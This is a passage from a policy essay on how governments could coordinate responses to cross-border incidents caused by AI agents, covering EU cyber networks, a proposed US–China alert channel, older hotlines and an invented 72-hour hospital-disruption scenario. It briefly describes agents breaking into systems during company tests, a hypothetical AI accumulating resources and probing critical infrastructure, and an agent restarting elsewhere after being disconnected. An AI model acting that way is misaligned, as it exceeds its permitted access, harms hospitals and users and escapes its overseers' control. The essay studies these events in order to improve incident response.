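The EU has the most developed system. Under the NIS2 directive, a hospital or power company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and indicate whether it could affect other countries. National cyber teams then share information through the CSIRTs Network (CSIRT is another name for a CERT). If the incident grows, EU-CyCLONe, a network of the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state, prepares a common assessment for ministers.

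EU law defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. Officials don't have to know the cause, so a disruption to hospitals in Belgium and France could qualify before anyone knew that an AI agent was responsible. A 2025 law set up a reserve of private cybersecurity companies that member states can call on.

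This system has a gap for AI incidents, because the hospital's warning goes to the cyber authorities while an AI company's report goes to the AI Office. The Commission runs the AI Office and takes part in EU-CyCLONe during large incidents, so Commission staff could match the two reports. But AI companies have at least two days to report, and the hospital needs help before then.

Countries outside the EU are not members of either network, though the EU can make agreements that let them join particular activities. If the operator is in California and the server is in Singapore, the EU still has to ask outsiders to stop the agent.

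### The UN directory and the AI safety institutes

Since May 2024 the UN has kept a directory of government contact points for cyber incidents. More than 100 states have named a diplomat, a technical official or both, and UN staff send test messages to see who replies. The directory is most useful to a government that has no contacts in the country it needs to reach. Kenya, for instance, could look up the right office in Singapore on a Saturday night, but that office might not answer, since the scheme is voluntary and creates no duty to act. Companies can't use the directory to find out whom to warn.

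The international network of AI safety institutes has the expertise that most cyber teams lack, but no emergency role. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work. During an incident, an institute could help a cyber team read an agent's logs or predict what the agent might try next. But someone would have to contact the institute promptly, which did not happen after the Medicare breach.

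### The US–China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents at talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the talks did not cover American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a relationship full of mistrust and accusations of AI theft, but reports that experts still saw room for the two countries to agree on communication procedures.

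Late on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

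Washington calls the accompanying talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If "SI" covers only the most advanced models, a large group of agents built on a small downloadable model might not be covered.

Most of the terms of the US-China incident channel are still missing. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The original American proposal concerned threats to national security, and a break-in at a statistics portal would be unlikely to qualify. EconoTimes found nothing public about who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent has spoken of swift notice but has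 not given a deadline in hours.

He also described the incidents as involving a country's own models, so it is unclear who should call if an American company's agent runs on a downloadable Chinese model. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the two governments still need to address.

In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described an agreement on military AI rather than model testing. He said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation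 should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would not have applied to the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins, which resulted from a company's tests. The Shenzhen meeting seems to have added no trigger, staff or deadline to the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

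### Lessons from older hotlines

The United States and China already had a leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, and a military telephone link, added in 2008, as Lawfare describes. Neither guarantees that the other side will take a call. In February 2023, after an American aircraft had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that this channel also lapsed when the US administration changed. The delegations had been poorly matched too, according to Brookings, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. A communication line for AI incidents needs officials with the same kind of expertise on both sides, working in a permanent office.

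Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers them as a model for AI but warns that they have limitations. The centers work best where a treaty specifies the message. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side notifies the other of certain missile launches at least 24 hours ahead.

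Since 2013 the centres have also been able to carry messages about cyber incidents, though there is far less agreement on what those messages should contain. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. This was a legitimate use of a crisis line, but the message was an accusation, and an AI channel with no agreed content could easily end up carrying mostly accusations.

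### What the proposals would add

In December 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries in London for the Athens Roundtable. Its report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, sets out ideas that had notable support among them, though not consensus. One complaint was that many organisations have never rehearsed their response plans, whereas nuclear and aviation companies must run regular exercises. The report recommends that regulators hold exercises with AI companies, and that governments decide beforehand who leads in an emergency and when special powers begin.

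RAND's report on loss of control similarly calls for companies and governments to agree on warning signs and escalation procedures in advance, because arguing about definitions during an incident delays containment. Both reports are right to recommend rehearsals. Even a simple exercise might have shown Services Australia that an urgent warning could sit unread in its public inbox.

The experts in London disagreed about common rules. Most wanted shared definitions and reporting standards, partly to stop companies from moving to the country with the laxest rules. Others doubted that countries with different resources and attitudes to risk could agree on them. The Future Society recommends systems that let countries exchange information without having identical laws. That is probably enough for an emergency, since Belgian and Kenyan officials can fill in the same form even if their AI laws have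 nothing in common.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, puts more weight on personal contact. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground on loss of control. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for international crises, since officials may not trust their ordinary telephones and email if an agent has been inside the network.

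*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China called off the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An emergency line should therefore stay open even when the regular meetings stop.

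Just Security's article on Grok makes the most specific proposal. When xAI's chatbot was producing sexualised images of real people, Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and the European Commission ordered the company to preserve documents. xAI responded by blocking the images only where they were illegal. The article attributes the uncoordinated response to missing channels rather than a lack of concern. It proposes that the AI safety institutes, including a Chinese counterpart, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that oblige each to respond as far as its own law allows. These measures could start within months, while a new treaty body might take a decade.

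The Grok case is only partly useful as a guide to incidents involving agents, because everyone knew which company to call and the dispute was largely about what each country's law allowed. Breaking into computers is a crime almost everywhere, but when an agent does it, the operator may be unknown. The institutes are also an odd choice to run an emergency network. The Future Society notes that the institutes have no enforcement powers and that their access to unreleased models depends on friendly relations with the companies. A cyber team could run the network and ask an institute for advice.

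The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, would start from existing law. Its Just Security article, *Governing AI Agents Globally*, argues that due diligence, human rights treaties and the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace already apply to agents. It recommends that the UN clarify how they apply and that countries expand the institutes' network. It acknowledges that no central body enforces these rules. Such clarification would help a government argue its case after an incident, but it wouldn't tell officials whom to contact during one.

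### Two countries, a region or the whole world

The table compares three ways to organise the response. The entries on speed and trust are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements on a large AI agent incident.

| | Bilateral line | Regional body | Global body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if both ends have staff | Hours, because members share procedures and practise together | A day or more if members must agree on a response, less if it only relays warnings |
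| Reach | Two countries | Its members, 27 in the EU's case | Nearly every country |
| Trust | Can work between rivals, but either side can stop answering | Fairly high, since members already share laws and institutions | Low at first, so governments would share less |
| Who is left out | All other countries | Outsiders, often including the home state | Places without a seat, such as Taiwan, and usually companies |

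Bilateral lines become impractical as more countries need to be connected. Five countries would need ten lines, and the UN's 193 members would need 18,528. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that some safety measures must be global but thinks the United States and China have to lay the foundation. That may be true of an ambitious treaty, but it seems too pessimistic for emergency contacts, because Australia and the United States could agree on a telephone number now without China's involvement.

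A hotline between two countries would work badly in a scenario described in Lawfare. An advanced AI system built by a laboratory in a third country starts accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China notices and calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act. The laboratory can probably stop the system faster than either of them, but its government is not included in the call.

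A global body with little power could fill this gap by keeping the contact list, relaying urgent warnings to everyone at once, and sifting reports from outside researchers. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. An agency that inspects companies would take years to negotiate, but the UN directory already exists and could carry a standard message about AI agents.

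One government at a time should coordinate the response. The first affected state to recognise the problem would start, through its national cyber team, and hand over to the operator's home state once the operator was known. If the home state refused, or had an obvious interest in protecting the company, the affected states would have to keep the job.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and false warnings

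A warning can give away more than its sender wants. If the US government tells China that an American agent got into a power company's systems, it also reveals something about what the agent can do and how its operator lost control. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. Such exchanges should be enough for a first warning.

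Other critics fear a loss of national control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that enforceable limits on American companies would let rivals catch up, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty also began with talks. The comparison is weak because governments called the 1921 conference that led to the treaty to limit their navies. R Street accepts that crisis channels would not constrain American AI development. A country with a duty to warn victims and answer calls would still be free to decide what its companies may build.

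Stopping a government from abusing the channel is harder. After a deliberate attack, a government could call the other side and blame a runaway agent. The recipient should therefore treat an alert as a claim to check, and ask for logs and proof that the agent has stopped. A government could also falsely claim that an exiled newspaper's server is running a dangerous agent, and ask the host state to disconnect it. The host state therefore needs to examine the evidence itself before it acts.

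Failing to communicate about an incident can also be dangerous. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical event as an attack. Chinese experts share this fear. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic but favours narrow measures such as communication about AI incidents and joint exercises.

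Suppose the agent that entered the Medicare portal had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead. Investigators would have found stolen credentials, no ransom demand and perhaps a trail leading to an American company, which would have looked a lot like espionage. Even a prompt call from Washington might not have convinced them that it was an accident, and 83 days without one would have made that explanation much harder to believe.

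### An invented example: the first 72 hours

The following case is invented, and its times are guesses. A small company in California runs an agent to collect figures on medicine stocks, using another company's model and rented servers in Singapore. At 6 pm on a Friday in Brussels (9 am in California), the agent disrupts the appointment systems of hospitals in Belgium, France and Kenya. The left column follows present arrangements. The right column assumes that all five countries have adopted the duties that seem transferable from health, nuclear, shipping and waste law, and have given their officials the powers to carry them out.

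| Present arrangements | With the transferable duties |
|---|---|
| Hour 0: The hospitals isolate their systems and switch to paper. None knows about the others. | Hour 0: The hospitals do the same. |
| Hour 12: The hospitals in Belgium and France warn their national cyber teams, within the EU's 24-hour limit. The Kenyan hospital calls its own national team. | Hour 12: The hospitals make the same calls. |
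| Hour 20: The Belgian and French teams find the same internet addresses in their records and compare notes through the EU network. Kenya works alone. | Hour 14: Belgium doesn't know the source, so it warns every country's round-the-clock contact point. France and Kenya reply that they have the same problem. |
| Hour 24: Belgium emails Singapore's national team, which forwards the complaint to the hosting company. The company suspends the server at hour 38 but keeps its customer's name confidential. | Hour 15: Belgium asks Singapore for an emergency disconnection. Singapore checks the evidence, and the hosting company copies the server and disconnects it by hour 19. |
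| Hour 40: The operator's software automatically restarts the agent on another server in Singapore. The disruption resumes. | Hour 20: Singapore gives the customer's name to the American contact point. US officials reach the operator's duty engineer, who ends all the agent's runs at hour 22. |
| Hour 48: EU-CyCLONe briefs European governments. Ministers ask whether a foreign state is attacking, and nobody can answer. | Hour 24: The United States tells all three affected states whose agent it was and that it has stopped. It orders the operator to preserve its records. |
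| Hour 72: The operator's staff return on Monday morning, find the complaint and stop the agent. They ask a lawyer whether they have to tell the hospitals. | Hour 30: The operator sends each hospital a first list of the credentials, files and accounts involved, with a note of what it has not checked. By hour 72 it has updated the list twice, and the five governments have agreed who will investigate. |

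Under present arrangements, nobody coordinates all five countries at any point. Under the new duties, Belgium coordinates them until hour 22 because it raised the alarm, and the United States takes over once it has reached the operator. The agent stops 50 hours sooner. The new duties don't shorten the first twelve hours, which depend on hospital staff recognising that the problem is more than a broken booking system.

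The response could still stall at hour 20. The hosting company may know its customer only as a reseller or by a false name, which would leave the United States with nobody to call. Singapore can keep disconnecting servers, but the agent may restart in a country whose contact point doesn't answer. The affected states would then have to keep blocking its traffic and cancelling credentials while Belgium continued to coordinate.

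The response could fail at hour 22 if the operator has no engineer on duty or insists that its agent is harmless. US officials would then need the legal power to have the runs stopped and a court that could act on a Saturday. A larger company might have the staff but spend the day arguing about whether the evidence was good enough.

The list of credentials that arrives at hour 30 is useful only to a hospital that can act on it. It arrives at midnight on Saturday in Brussels, which is 2 a.m. in Nairobi. If the Kenyan hospital has no security staff on duty, the stolen passwords may keep working until Monday, unless Kenya's national team has the people to step in or another country has specialists ready to help.
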